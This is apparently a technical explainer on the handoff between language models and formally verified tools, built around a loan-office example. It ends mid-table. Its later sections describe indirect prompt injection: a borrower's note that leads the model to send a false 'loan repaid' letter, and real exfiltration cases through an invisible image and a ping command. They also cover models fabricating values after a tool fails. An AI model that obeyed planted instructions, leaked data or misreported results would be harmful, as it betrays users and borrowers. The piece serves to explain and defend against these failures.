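# Language models that dispatch to verified code: security at the handoff

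## How a language model hands work to verified code

Some software systems split the work of answering a question between a language model and ordinary code. The model reads the request in plain English, picks a function that can answer it, fills in the inputs and then reports the result. In the strictest systems, the developers have proved that the function computes what it should, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. Researchers have built on this pattern since 2022, when an early router sent questions to symbolic modules such as calculators.

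Handing work to verified code is attractive because language models make mistakes in arithmetic and logic that a proved function does not. But the function works on whatever input it receives. Text has to become a function call before the code runs, and the result has to become text again afterwards. These two conversions make up the handoff. The proof covers neither of them, so ordinary errors concentrate there, and an attacker who cannot break the code has good reason to attack the handoff instead.

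### Tools, schemas and the call loop

A language model estimates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a study of how models learn the way tools behave, writes this probability as P(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the next token and x_<t is all the tokens before it. Software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces only text, so other software must act on that text to look up a record or send a letter.

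A tool is a function that the model can ask software to run. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. Its specification page, *Tools* (2026), requires each tool to have a unique name and an input schema, which declares the tool's parameters and their types in machine-readable form. Each tool also has a description in ordinary language. A tool call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, and dispatch is the model's choice of both.

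Take an assistant in a loan office with three tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| find_loans(borrower, status) | reads loan records and returns those that match |
| monthly_payment(principal, annual_rate, months) | computes the payment on a fixed-rate loan; verified code |
| send_notice(loan_id, text) | sends a letter to the borrower, a side effect that nobody can take back |

All three are typed tools: their schemas let software turn away arguments of the wrong kind before any code runs. The schema for monthly_payment might read:

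```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "principal":   { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
    "annual_rate": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 1 },
    "months":      { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 480 }
  },
  "required": ["principal", "annual_rate", "months"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Suppose a loan officer types, "What would a loan of 10,000 at 6% cost per month over a year?" The request then goes through five steps.

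1. The application sends the model the officer's sentence together with the definitions of the three tools. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the definitions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the top of the conversation. The model reads them as text, like everything else.
2. The model generates a call to monthly_payment with principal 10000, annual_rate 0.06 and months 12. Along the way it has turned "6%" into 0.06 and "a year" into 12.
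3. The application checks the arguments against the schema and runs the function, which returns 860.66.
4. The application adds this result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model writes the answer, "The payment would be 860.66 a month", or generates another call, and then the loop continues from step 3.

The text-to-call crossing happens in step 2 and the result-to-text crossing in step 5. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop and adds that the model receives the schema and the result but never the implementation, so it cannot inspect the proof behind monthly_payment. It picks the tool by its name and a few lines of description, so the proof gives monthly_payment no advantage over an unproved tool with a more inviting description.

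The blog post *better models worse tools* describes two ways to get well-formed arguments out of a model. A developer can ask for them and check afterwards, which relies on the model following a convention it has learned. Or the developer can constrain the sampler, the component that draws each token, so that it skips any token that would break the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* takes the second approach and gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. An unconstrained model might send the string "two" or "2", but the constraint ensures that the argument is always a number and that the named tool always exists. It doesn't ensure that the number is correct, so the model could still send 2 when three people are travelling.

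Developers can also give the model fewer arguments to fill in. OpenAI advises them not to have it supply values the application already knows. If the officer has a loan open on the screen, the application can pass the principal itself, which gives the model one less chance to make a mistake. The model still has to supply values the application doesn't already hold, such as a rate that someone has just typed in a sentence.

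### What the proof promises

Verified code comes with a specification, the formal statement of what the code must return and for which inputs. The condition on the inputs is the precondition. The condition on the result is the postcondition. A machine-checked proof then establishes, for every possible input x:

if Precondition(x) holds, then f(x) finishes and Postcondition(x, f(x)) holds.

For monthly_payment, let P be the principal, n the number of months and i the annual rate divided by 12. The precondition is the set of ranges in the schema. For the postcondition, follow the balance of the loan. It starts at B₀ = P, and each month it grows by the interest and shrinks by the payment M:

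Bₖ = Bₖ₋₁ × (1 + i) − M

The payment is right when the balance reaches zero after the last month, Bₙ = 0. Solving for M gives

M = P × i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)

and the postcondition requires the function to return this amount rounded to the nearest cent. (The precondition leaves out a rate of zero because the formula would divide zero by zero.) With P = 10,000, i = 0.06 / 12 = 0.005 and n = 12, the result is 860.66.

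If the model mistakenly passes 0.6 instead of 0.06, the schema accepts the value and the precondition holds, because 0.6 is a number between 0 and 1. The schema would reject 6, a much larger error. With 0.6, the monthly rate becomes 0.05 and the function returns 1,128.25, the correct payment for a loan at 60%. The theorem still holds, but the officer quotes a payment that is 267.59 too high.

A stricter schema helps somewhat. A ceiling of 0.36 on the rate would reject 0.6 but accept 0.16 or 0.006. No range can separate a wrong rate from a right one when a borrower might pay either. The function never receives the officer's sentence, so its specification and proof cannot cover what the officer meant.

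A published theorem has the same form. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows. They illustrate their method with a small function, reduce, that computes the remainder of x after division by Q = 3329. Its precondition is x < 2Q. Its postcondition is that the function succeeds and returns x mod Q, so an input of 5,000 gives 1,671. The theorem does not cover an x of 2Q or more. It also does not ensure that x is the number the calling program meant to pass. If the program passes 5,000 instead of 500, the input still meets the precondition, and the function returns 1,671 instead of 500.

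### What the authors of proofs still trust

People who verify software usually publish a list of what their theorems assume, called the trusted base. Ho and colleagues trust the Rust compiler and the machine the code runs on. They also trust the two programs that translate the Rust code into Lean, the language in which they write their proofs, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks those proofs. They assume that their formal specifications match the published cryptographic standards, that the conditions on the public functions capture the behaviour people want, and that the code calling their functions meets the preconditions. The theorems do not cover leaks through timing.

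The kernel checks the proofs, so they do not need to be trusted, and AI agents could do most of the proving.

The caller of a cryptographic library is other software, which engineers can review line by line, whereas the caller in the loan office is a language model. A schema check in step 3 can make sure that the model's arguments meet the precondition, which restores that item on the list. The check cannot make sure that the call is the one intended, an assumption Ho and colleagues had no reason to write down.

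Other verification projects in 2026 also make the specification the main item on their lists. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs of about 600,000 lines that need essentially no human review, but people still need to review the theorem statements, because the proof establishes only what they state. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote both the security software and its specifications. The remaining risk is a correct proof of a wrong specification, so a person compares the specification with the standard. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) verifies programs for graphics processors under exact arithmetic and leaves rounding to ordinary tests. The loan office would also want to settle how rounding is checked, because a theorem about real numbers does not by itself cover amounts rounded to the cent.

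In one case from April 2026, these boundaries predicted quite well where bugs would turn up. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a programmer's attack on lean-zip, a compression library with a proof that decompression exactly undoes compression for any input under one gigabyte. An AI agent ran more than 105 million automated tests with malformed inputs and found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The other was in the library's archive-header reader, which had no proofs. It took a file size from an untrusted header and tried to reserve that much memory, so a 156-byte file could crash the program. This was one library tested over one weekend, and no language model chooses its inputs in normal use. Still, the header reader failed because it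 passed a number from outside into the program without checking it, and a model does much the same job when it fills in arguments.

### The chance of a correct answer

For a request that needs one call, the chance that every step goes right is a product of four conditional chances:

P(all correct) = P(right tool) × P(right arguments | right tool) × P(right computation | right call) × P(faithful report | right result)

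Because each chance is conditional on the steps before it, the formula does not require the steps to be independent. The proof sets the chance of a right computation to 1, granted the trusted base, and leaves the other chances where they were. With purely illustrative figures,

0.95 × 0.97 × 1 × 0.96 ≈ 0.88

Roughly one answer in eight is wrong, although the code never fails. If the office had used unproved code that was right 99% of the time, the chance of a correct answer would have been 0.876 instead of 0.885, so the proof adds less than one percentage point here. It may add far more where the computation is hard, as in cryptography. Longer requests fail more often. Finding a borrower's late loans, working out a new payment and sending a notice takes three calls. If the chances of choosing the right tool and arguments are the same for each call, the chance of success falls to about 0.75,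 even if all three tools work perfectly.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) also argues, without the arithmetic, that reliability depends on which tool the model selects and how it integrates the results, and that both are often brittle. *Position* (2026), which argues for tighter links between models and solvers, lists failures that fit the formula closely. The model may answer without calling the tool, translate the problem wrongly, or override the tool's result when it differs from what the model expected.

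Measurements suggest that a model's chance of choosing the right tool can differ from its chance of writing the right arguments. *AgentFlux* (2025) tested a small model that scored 16% on the paper's measure of tool use. The score rose to 60.8% when a stronger model chose the tools, but only to 28.8% when the stronger model wrote the arguments instead. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), a study of an assistant for checking cryptographic proofs, graded the two steps separately. The model's first call went to the expected tool in 86.3% to 89.0% of cases, and its arguments were correct 100% of the time. However, the perfect score comes from 22 queries in which the user stated the value outright, such as a job number, so the model only had to copy it. That is weak evidence about the loan office, where the model has to convert 6% into 0.06.

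A model can also fail when it reports a result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models deliberately unusable tool results. They found that 14.10% of the responses were dishonest, meaning that the model either asserted a value the result could not support or declined and gave an invented reason. Their test covers only calls that have already failed, so this figure does not estimate the 0.96 above. It is more relevant to silent nulls, which are empty or missing results marked as successes.

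### What an attacker can reach

The errors described so far are accidental, and the chance of 0.95 is an average over ordinary requests. An attacker needs only one text that reliably misleads the model, however well the model does on average.

Prompt injection, text that the model follows as an instruction, can enter the loan office's system in three places. The records that find_loans reads include text that borrowers wrote, for instance in a box for explaining a late payment, and a borrower could put an instruction there. The tool descriptions, which the model reads before it chooses a tool, may come from an outside supplier. Tool results may come from a server that someone else runs or has broken into. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A post on the Model Context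 Protocol (2026) blog recommends the same caution toward anything a tool brings in from outside. Because the office has send_notice as well as find_loans, an instruction planted in a record could cause the model to send a letter to a customer.

The attacker does not control the code of monthly_payment, its specification, its proof or the software that runs the loop, and does not type the officer's request. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) makes similar assumptions about AI agents that test websites for weaknesses. In that paper, the attacker owns the website and can serve any content, including hidden instructions. The model may be fully under the attacker's influence, but the paper assumes that the program checking the model's actions is correct and that nobody has tampered with it.

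The assumption that an attacker cannot supply the proof matters. In July 2026 the Lean developers (2026) fixed a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Such a bug poses little risk to an office that writes its own proofs or takes them from people it trusts, but an office that accepts proofs from strangers would have to treat the proof checker as something an attacker can reach.

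## Wrong tools and wrong arguments without an attacker, 2022 to 2026

### A calculator behind a language model

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), a May 2022 paper from the company AI21 Labs, described a system that sent each question to the module, or "expert", best able to answer it. Some experts were language models, and others were symbolic programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. A trained neural network, the router, chose among them, and a question that matched no expert went to a general-purpose language model.

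The router could pass a question to another language model nearly unchanged, but for a calculator it first had to extract the operation and the numbers from the sentence. Karpas and colleagues left the choice of module for a separate discussion and concentrated on this extraction, because people can express the same calculation in so many ways. For example, "Three minus 1" states a subtraction outright, but recognizing one in "I lost one ball" requires knowing that losing something reduces the count. They expected any system to fail on some sentences like this, but thought that rigorous training could make extraction reliable in simple cases.

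To test this, they applied prompt tuning to a 7-billion-parameter model. Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short run of input vectors, in this case ten, placed before the question. The training questions came from templates such as "How much is 58 plus 12?" The calculator did all the arithmetic, so, as the paper points out, every wrong answer came from passing it the wrong operation or the wrong numbers. The scores therefore measure almost only how well the model turns a question into a calculator call.

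| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, one-digit numbers | Addition, up to nine digits | 1.00 |
| Multiplication, one-digit numbers | Multiplication, up to nine digits | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Numbers written as words | Numbers written as digits | 0.987 |
| Numbers written as digits | Numbers written as words | 0.156 |
| Addition | Multiplication | 0.97 |
| Division | Multiplication | 0.23 |
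| Single operations | A sum that contains a product | 0.01 |

Once the model had learned to copy numbers into a call, their length hardly mattered. By comparison, GPT-3 without a calculator got 80.4% of three-digit additions right but only 9.3% of five-digit ones. Unfamiliar wording was a much bigger problem. A model that handled "27" perfectly usually failed on "twenty seven", and one trained on division mostly sent the calculator the wrong input when the question called for multiplication. Some results also varied widely between runs. Training on multiplication and testing on addition gave an average of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which suggests that some runs worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

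Most of these gaps closed when the training questions covered the missing wording. The model was also small by later standards, and a current one reads "twenty seven" without special training. But the experiments showed early on that the handoff to an exact calculator can be right only 16% of the time, and that tests using only digits would miss the problem.

### Four errors and what a type check catches

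Later studies distinguish several kinds of dispatch error. The model can choose the wrong tool, give the right tool a wrong argument, make an unnecessary call, or fail to make one that the request required. The schema check in the loan office catches only some of these errors.

| Error | Example | Does the schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The officer asks to see a borrower's late loans and the model calls send_notice | Only if the tool doesn't exist or the arguments don't fit it |
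| Wrong argument | 6% becomes 0.6 | No |
| Wrong argument | The number of months is missing, or is the word "twelve" | Yes |
| Needless call | The officer asks what "principal" means and the model searches the loan records | No |
| Missing call | The officer asks for a monthly payment and the model writes a figure of its own | No, because there is no call to check |

How much a schema check helps depends on how common each kind of error is. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of 18 open-weight models on 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. The best model got 91.2% of the calls right. About 4.4% of its calls had a fault that software can detect, such as unreadable output, a wrong type, a missing parameter or an invented name. Another 4.4% had a plausible but wrong value or were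 unnecessary. A perfect schema check would therefore have removed about half of its errors, if every retry succeeded. On a second set of nearly 36,000 requests, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, sent a wrong value in 4.77% of cases and a wrong type in 0.03%. A schema check would have caught about one in six of its errors on that set.

*Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios from tool specifications, found a similar imbalance. Wrong values were the main fault in 223 failing records and wrong types in 31.

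A model can send a wrong value even when the schema lists every permitted value. *BioTool* (2026) tested models on biomedical databases, where a search for related molecules can run in several modes. One mode, "blastp", compares proteins with proteins, and another, "tblastn", compares them with translated genetic sequences. The schema accepts either name. GPT-5.1 sent a wrong value in 28.9% of the test cases. The loan office's find_loans has the same weakness, because a wrong but permitted status could return an empty list that looks like an answer.

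Missing parameters are easier to deal with, because software can reject each incomplete call and return an error that lists what is missing. On a test with unfamiliar tools, *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) recorded GPT-5 leaving out required parameters 8.7 times per task at one difficulty level.

A value that the user never gave is a harder case. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, reports that models tend to invent a plausible value when a request leaves one out, instead of asking for it. If the loan officer forgets to mention the length of the loan, the model may fill in 12 months. Marking months as required doesn't prevent this, because a call with an invented 12 passes the check.

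Yeats and colleagues tried to catch such errors by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the end of a call and estimates whether the call is wrong. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probe also flagged about 34% of correct calls from models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% from models with about 8 billion. An office might accept that many false alarms before sending a letter, but probably not before every calculation. The method also needs access to the activations, which developers of closed models don't usually give their customers.

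### Calls that never happen

Missing calls don't appear in a log of tool errors, so researchers have to look for them deliberately. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured separately whether models recognised that a task needed a tool and whether they then used one. On tasks that needed outside functions, almost all the errors were omissions. DeepSeek-R1 left out required tools at a rate of 0.44, mostly because it failed to act on a need it had recognised. On tasks where only some steps needed a tool, models also overestimated how many did.

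Stronger models may skip a tool because they can manage without it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, turned worked solutions to mathematics problems into about 12,000 small Python tools and gave models the ones that each problem required. GPT-5 answered 99.2% of the problems correctly but used a tool on just 3.9% of them. Claude 4.6 used one on 65.6% and scored 98.4%. Skipping the tool hardly matters on a mathematics test, but in the loan office it means that a payment the model works out for itself has no proof behind it, however often such figures are right. Developers can force the model to call a tool every time, but it will then make calls even for questions that don't require one.

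### Similar tools and growing catalogues

The loan office has three tools that do clearly different things. Real catalogues are larger, and many of their tools overlap. The overlap seems to cause more wrong choices than the number of tools does. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) gave a model the right tool, alone or with up to four others. The model chose correctly 94.5% of the time with the right tool alone, and 93.5% with four others drawn at random from the library. When the added tools were the ones most similar to the right one, accuracy fell to 78% with one added and 69.75% with four.

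Growth makes overlap more likely, and it also forces a change in design. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, put a tool's description at roughly 200 tokens, so a list of 100 tools takes up 20,000 tokens before the model has read the question. Most large systems therefore search the catalogue first and show the model a shortlist. This splits the chance of choosing the right tool into two factors:

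P(right tool) = P(right tool on the shortlist) × P(model picks it | it is on the shortlist)

Both factors get worse as the catalogue grows. A common search method represents each tool description as a point in space, with similar meanings close together, and returns the points nearest to the request. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that growing a library from 100 to 500 scientific tools sometimes lowered accuracy, which it attributes to crowding in this space. Two versions of a thermodynamic calculator with slightly different assumptions end up next to each other, and the wrong one can push the right one off the shortlist. If both are shortlisted, the model still has to tell them apart. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a basic search method scored 0.496 with 4,000 tools and 0.415 with 8,000, on a measure that combines the share of needed tools it found with the share of its results that were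 needed.

A longer shortlist improves the first factor and worsens the second. Repantis and colleagues measured both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 120 test requests and a catalogue of 370 functions. They compared fixed-length shortlists with a learned method that chose a length for each request.

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Model picks it if it is there | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
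| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The model chose more accurately from short lists, but the list of five gave slightly better results overall because it omitted the right tool less often. The comparison also slightly overstates how much short lists help the model choose, because they tend to contain the right tool when the request is easy, which makes the choice easier too. Some of the errors may be harmless swaps between near-duplicates, since the catalogue includes both calc_area_triangle and calculate_triangle_area and the test accepts only one right answer per request.

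A swap between equivalent tools matters more when only one of them is verified. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found that 169 of 367,174 tools written for the Model Context Protocol were called send_email, with 78 different sets of parameters. In August and September 2026 they offered five recent models pairs of tools that were identical except for one detail. When one tool called the recipient field "to" and the other called it "recipient_id", the models picked the "recipient_id" tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When the second tool called the field "receiver" instead, they picked it 35% to 51% of the time. The models probably, and reasonably, took "recipient_id" to mean an account number and not an email address. They also preferred separate fields to a single bundled object, and when tools differed only in name they often picked whichever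 came first.

In the loan office, field names and list order could therefore decide whether the model calls monthly_payment or an unproved calculator listed beside it. This can happen without anyone planning it, although a supplier who wants more calls could exploit it. The same study also found that when a request asked for a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Giving the verified tool clear, separate fields is therefore an easy way to get the model to use it.

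### Rules that choose the tool

Because overlap causes much of the trouble, one remedy is to let ordinary code decide which tools the model sees. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave every tool a short contract that lists what it needs and what it produces. In the loan office, send_notice needs a loan number and find_loans produces one. For a request to send a borrower a notice, a search through the contracts finds the shortest path, which is find_loans and then send_notice. The software shows the model only find_loans until the loan number is known, so the model can't send the notice too early.

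They tested four models on 102 tasks with 100 tools, many of them deliberately similar.

| What the model sees | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 83% | 1.25 |
| The 5 best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 |
| The next tool on the path | 99% | 0.01 |

The keyword list did worse than no filter, because a tool can share many words with a request and still be the wrong one for the next step. The contract method's near-perfect score mostly shows that the search works when the contracts are right, since with one tool on the list the model has nothing left to choose. Each task also came with its goal already written in the form the search needs. In an office, something has to turn the officer's sentence into that goal, and a mistake there would lead the search to the wrong tool. The model also still fills in the arguments, so it could send the notice to the wrong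 borrower.

*ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives each of nearly 47,000 tools a short sequence of codes, so that related tools share their first codes, and trains the model to write these sequences. A tree of all valid sequences keeps the model from writing an invalid sequence, but the model can still write a valid one for the wrong tool.

*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) goes furthest by taking dispatch away from the model altogether. Its router (here, software that chooses between solvers rather than between language models) runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, alongside Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The router sorts questions into arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems, then sends the first three groups to exact solvers and the word problems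 to the model.

The router uses the order of word and symbol types in a question and ignores most of its content. It replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 classes, such as command, number, operator or name, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Each group has a small machine that reads this sequence one class at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and accepts the question if it stops in one of the states designated for acceptance.

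An algorithm called L* learns these machines through yes-or-no queries. For each query, Phi-4-mini or a simple rule determines whether a given sequence belongs to the group. When L* has enough answers, it proposes a machine and tests it on 40 labelled examples. Any example the machine gets wrong goes back into the process. After training, the router sorts a question in less than 0.05 milliseconds without calling the model.

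On 100 new questions, asked three times each, the system was right 98.3% of the time. An agent built on the same model, with the same solvers available as tools, managed 58.7%. Only part of this gap comes from better dispatch. The two systems scored as follows:

| Group (25 questions each) | Router | Tool-calling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 95% |
| Algebra | 100% | 76% |
| Logic | 100% | 59% |
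| Word problems | 93% | 5% |

Word problems, which no solver handles, account for more than half of the difference. The router's score on them depends on letting the model write up to 512 tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 30 tokens, that score fell to 12% and the router's overall score fell to 78.0%. The other three groups are the fairer test of dispatch, and on those the router scored 100% while the agent averaged about 77%. The agent often didn't call the solver on logic questions, and it produced malformed calls on algebra.

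There are good reasons to doubt that large models would gain as much. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the perfect sorting to the four groups looking very different. Their earlier hand-written rules also sorted every question correctly, so the learned grammar added no accuracy on this test. Overlapping tools would be much harder to tell apart. A grammar that keeps only the shape of a sentence might reduce both "Find Ms Hale" and "Notify Ms Hale" to a command and a name, although one reads a record and the other sends a letter. The solvers also extract their inputs with fixed text patterns. That works on questions generated from templates, but an officer who types "six per cent over a year" brings back the problem that Karpas and colleagues had in 2022.

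Filtering also helps larger models less, because they make fewer of these mistakes. In Babu and Iyer's test, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools visible, while the filter raised the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku from 48% to 94%. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, November 2026) found a similar pattern with a learned router that shortlists tools. Rai fixed the analysis in advance and ran three open-weight models on 119 tasks in a simulated company. The router raised the success rate of the weakest model, Nemotron-3-Nano, from 36.1% to 56.3%. Gemma-4 stayed at 86.6%, and Qwen3.8 fell from 85.7% to 82.4%, a change too small to mean much.

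Qwen3.8 gained far more when Rai let it write short scripts that called the tools, reaching 99.2% without any router. For the other two models, the scripts worked well only if the tool descriptions also explained what each tool returns. Without that information, Gemma-4's success rate fell by 22.7 percentage points and Nemotron's by 39.5. A model that chains calls has to know the form of the results as well as the inputs, though input schemas get most of the attention.

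Shortlisting tools has mixed results for stronger commercial models. *TRACER* (2026) chooses a shortlist based on the steps the model has already taken. When shown 5 of 128 tools instead of the full list, GPT-5.4 chose the right one 4.7 percentage points more often, while Grok-4 did about equally well either way. On a set of banking tasks, both models did better with the full list than with the best shortlist, GPT-5.4 by 3.4 points and Grok-4 by 2.1. These tests always supplied the correct earlier steps, so they don't measure how a wrong choice affects later calls.

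## Instructions hidden in data, 2022 to 2026

Attackers can cause dispatch errors on purpose through prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use the term for a user tricking a chatbot into an embarrassing answer. That is closer to jailbreaking, which involves a user and a company whose rules the user wants to get around. Prompt injection adds a third party, whose text reaches a model that someone else is using.

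### An attacker who never talks to the model

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker didn't have to use the system. In early discussions, people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. But applications had begun to give models web pages, emails and documents to read, so anyone who could get text into one of these could try to instruct the model. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection.

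One target was Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Text on the page could steer the chat even if the text was invisible to the user. An attacker could also send the text by email, plant it in a public code repository or hide it in an image. A short instruction could make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. A model that reads and sends email might leak its user's messages or pass the injected text on to other people, like a computer worm. The demonstrations came without success rates, but they showed that retrieved text could influence which tools a model called.

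### One sequence of tokens

The attack works because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Once the loan office's model has called find_loans, that sequence holds the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the officer's request and the loan records. The probability of the next token therefore depends on both the officer's request and any note from a borrower in those records. Applications put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. They provide evidence about who wrote each part without guaranteeing that the model's output will reflect the distinction.

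Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, note that flaws like this have a long history. Early telephone networks carried commands and voices on the same line, and a 2600 Hz tone signalled that the caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, so callers could use it to make free calls. This stopped working when the phone system moved commands to a separate channel.

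SQL injection has the same cause and a similar cure. Suppose the code behind find_loans builds its query by pasting a borrower's name between two quotation marks. A name that itself contains a quotation mark ends the value early, and the database then reads the rest of the name as part of the command. A prepared statement prevents this by sending the database a template first:

```sql
SELECT * FROM loans WHERE borrower = ?
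```

The database parses the template and settles the structure of the query, which has one slot for a value. The name arrives separately and goes into the slot without any parsing. If S(q, v) is the structure that the database executes for template q and value v, then

S(q, v) = S(q, v′) for any two values v and v′.

SQL's formal grammar makes this guarantee possible. It determines which parts of a query are commands and which are values, so the database can fix the commands before it receives any values.

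English has no such grammar, and a language model has no parsing step in which to apply one. "The borrower should receive a letter by Friday" might be a clerk's remark in one record and an instruction in another. The SQL guarantee would also require the model to choose the same calls whatever the records contained, but the officer may want the choice to depend on them, for example when asking for a reminder to be sent to every borrower whose loan is late. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, adds that agents often need to take new instructions from what they read, such as when they load an add-on that explains how to carry out a task.

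### A well-formed letter that nobody ordered

Suppose the officer asks for a summary of this month's late loans. The model calls find_loans, and one of the records has a note in which the borrower has hidden an instruction to send a letter about a different loan. If the model follows it, the next call might be:

```json
{
  "name": "send_notice",
  "arguments": {
    "loan_id": "L-2093",
    "text": "Your loan has been repaid in full. No further payments are due."
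  }
}
```

The call passes the schema check because the tool exists, the loan number belongs to a real loan and the text is a string. It should pass, since an officer could have ordered the same letter. A type describes the shape of a value but doesn't record where the value came from or who wanted the call, which is the only problem here. Proving send_notice correct wouldn't help either, since the letter would go to the right address for L-2093.

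Types can help a little to protect the model from instructions hidden in the data it reads. Most fields that find_loans returns could be numbers or dates, which can't hold a sentence. But the note is free text, so a type check would accept anything written there.

The hidden instruction can do harm without triggering a tool call. It could lead the model to leave a loan out of the summary or misreport a payment that monthly_payment had computed correctly. Injection can therefore corrupt both what the model sends to the code and what it reports to the user.

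### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's best-known warning is that an attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might control, and a way to send information out. The loan office has all three, because its records hold private data and borrowers' notes, and send_notice sends text outside the office. A borrower could plant an instruction to send a notice about their own loan that includes other people's details.

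Data can leak through channels that are easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data just by loading an image, because the address it requests can contain the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two real cases. In the first, an injection put instructions into the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server through an invisible image. In the second, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running ping, a simple network test. An instruction hidden in a code file could make it read secret keys and send them out in the address that ping looked up.

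Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found flaws of this kind between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. The model remained just as likely to follow the hidden instructions. Users who combine tools from several suppliers can't count on any vendor to block that route for them.

Removing one of the three ingredients prevents theft but not every harm. The false letter about L-2093, for example, requires only a note that the model will follow and a tool with a side effect, not private data.

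### Defences inside the model

This would matter much less if models reliably ignored instructions in data. Fixing the model is attractive because one hardened model would protect every application that uses it, and developers wouldn't have to work out in advance which calls are safe.

StruQ was designed to protect language models in the way that databases are protected from SQL injection, by keeping instructions separate from data. The application passes its prompt and its data separately to a front end, a small program that joins them with reserved separator tokens and deletes anything in the data that could imitate the separators. Chen and colleagues trained models on ordinary examples and on examples whose data contained an extra instruction that the correct answer ignored. Every hand-written attack they tested on the resulting Llama and Mistral models succeeded less than 2% of the time,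 and the models' ordinary answers got little or no worse.

Attacks optimised by software were more successful. On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate of one method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack, from 97% to 9%. For another method, which uses the target model's gradients to choose tokens, the rate fell only from 97% to 58%. The front end strictly separates prompt from data, but the model still reads both as a single sequence and has only learned to treat them differently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't fully secure. OpenAI later used a similar scheme with more levels in GPT-4o mini, where tool results rank below user messages.

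Other defences leave the model unchanged. Some change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the data. Others add a detector, a separate classifier that looks for injected instructions in what the model reads or writes. Another approach tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the data. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the software assumes the data contained an instruction.

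### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most defences of this kind did very well in their own papers, but often against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of these defences against attackers who could change their approach. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In all their attacks, the attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to produce the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways: with gradients, with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, with a language model that mutated the most successful texts, and with more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes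 of the automated attacks by hand.

Ten of the twelve defences deal with prompt injection. Nine of those have a comparable success rate:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
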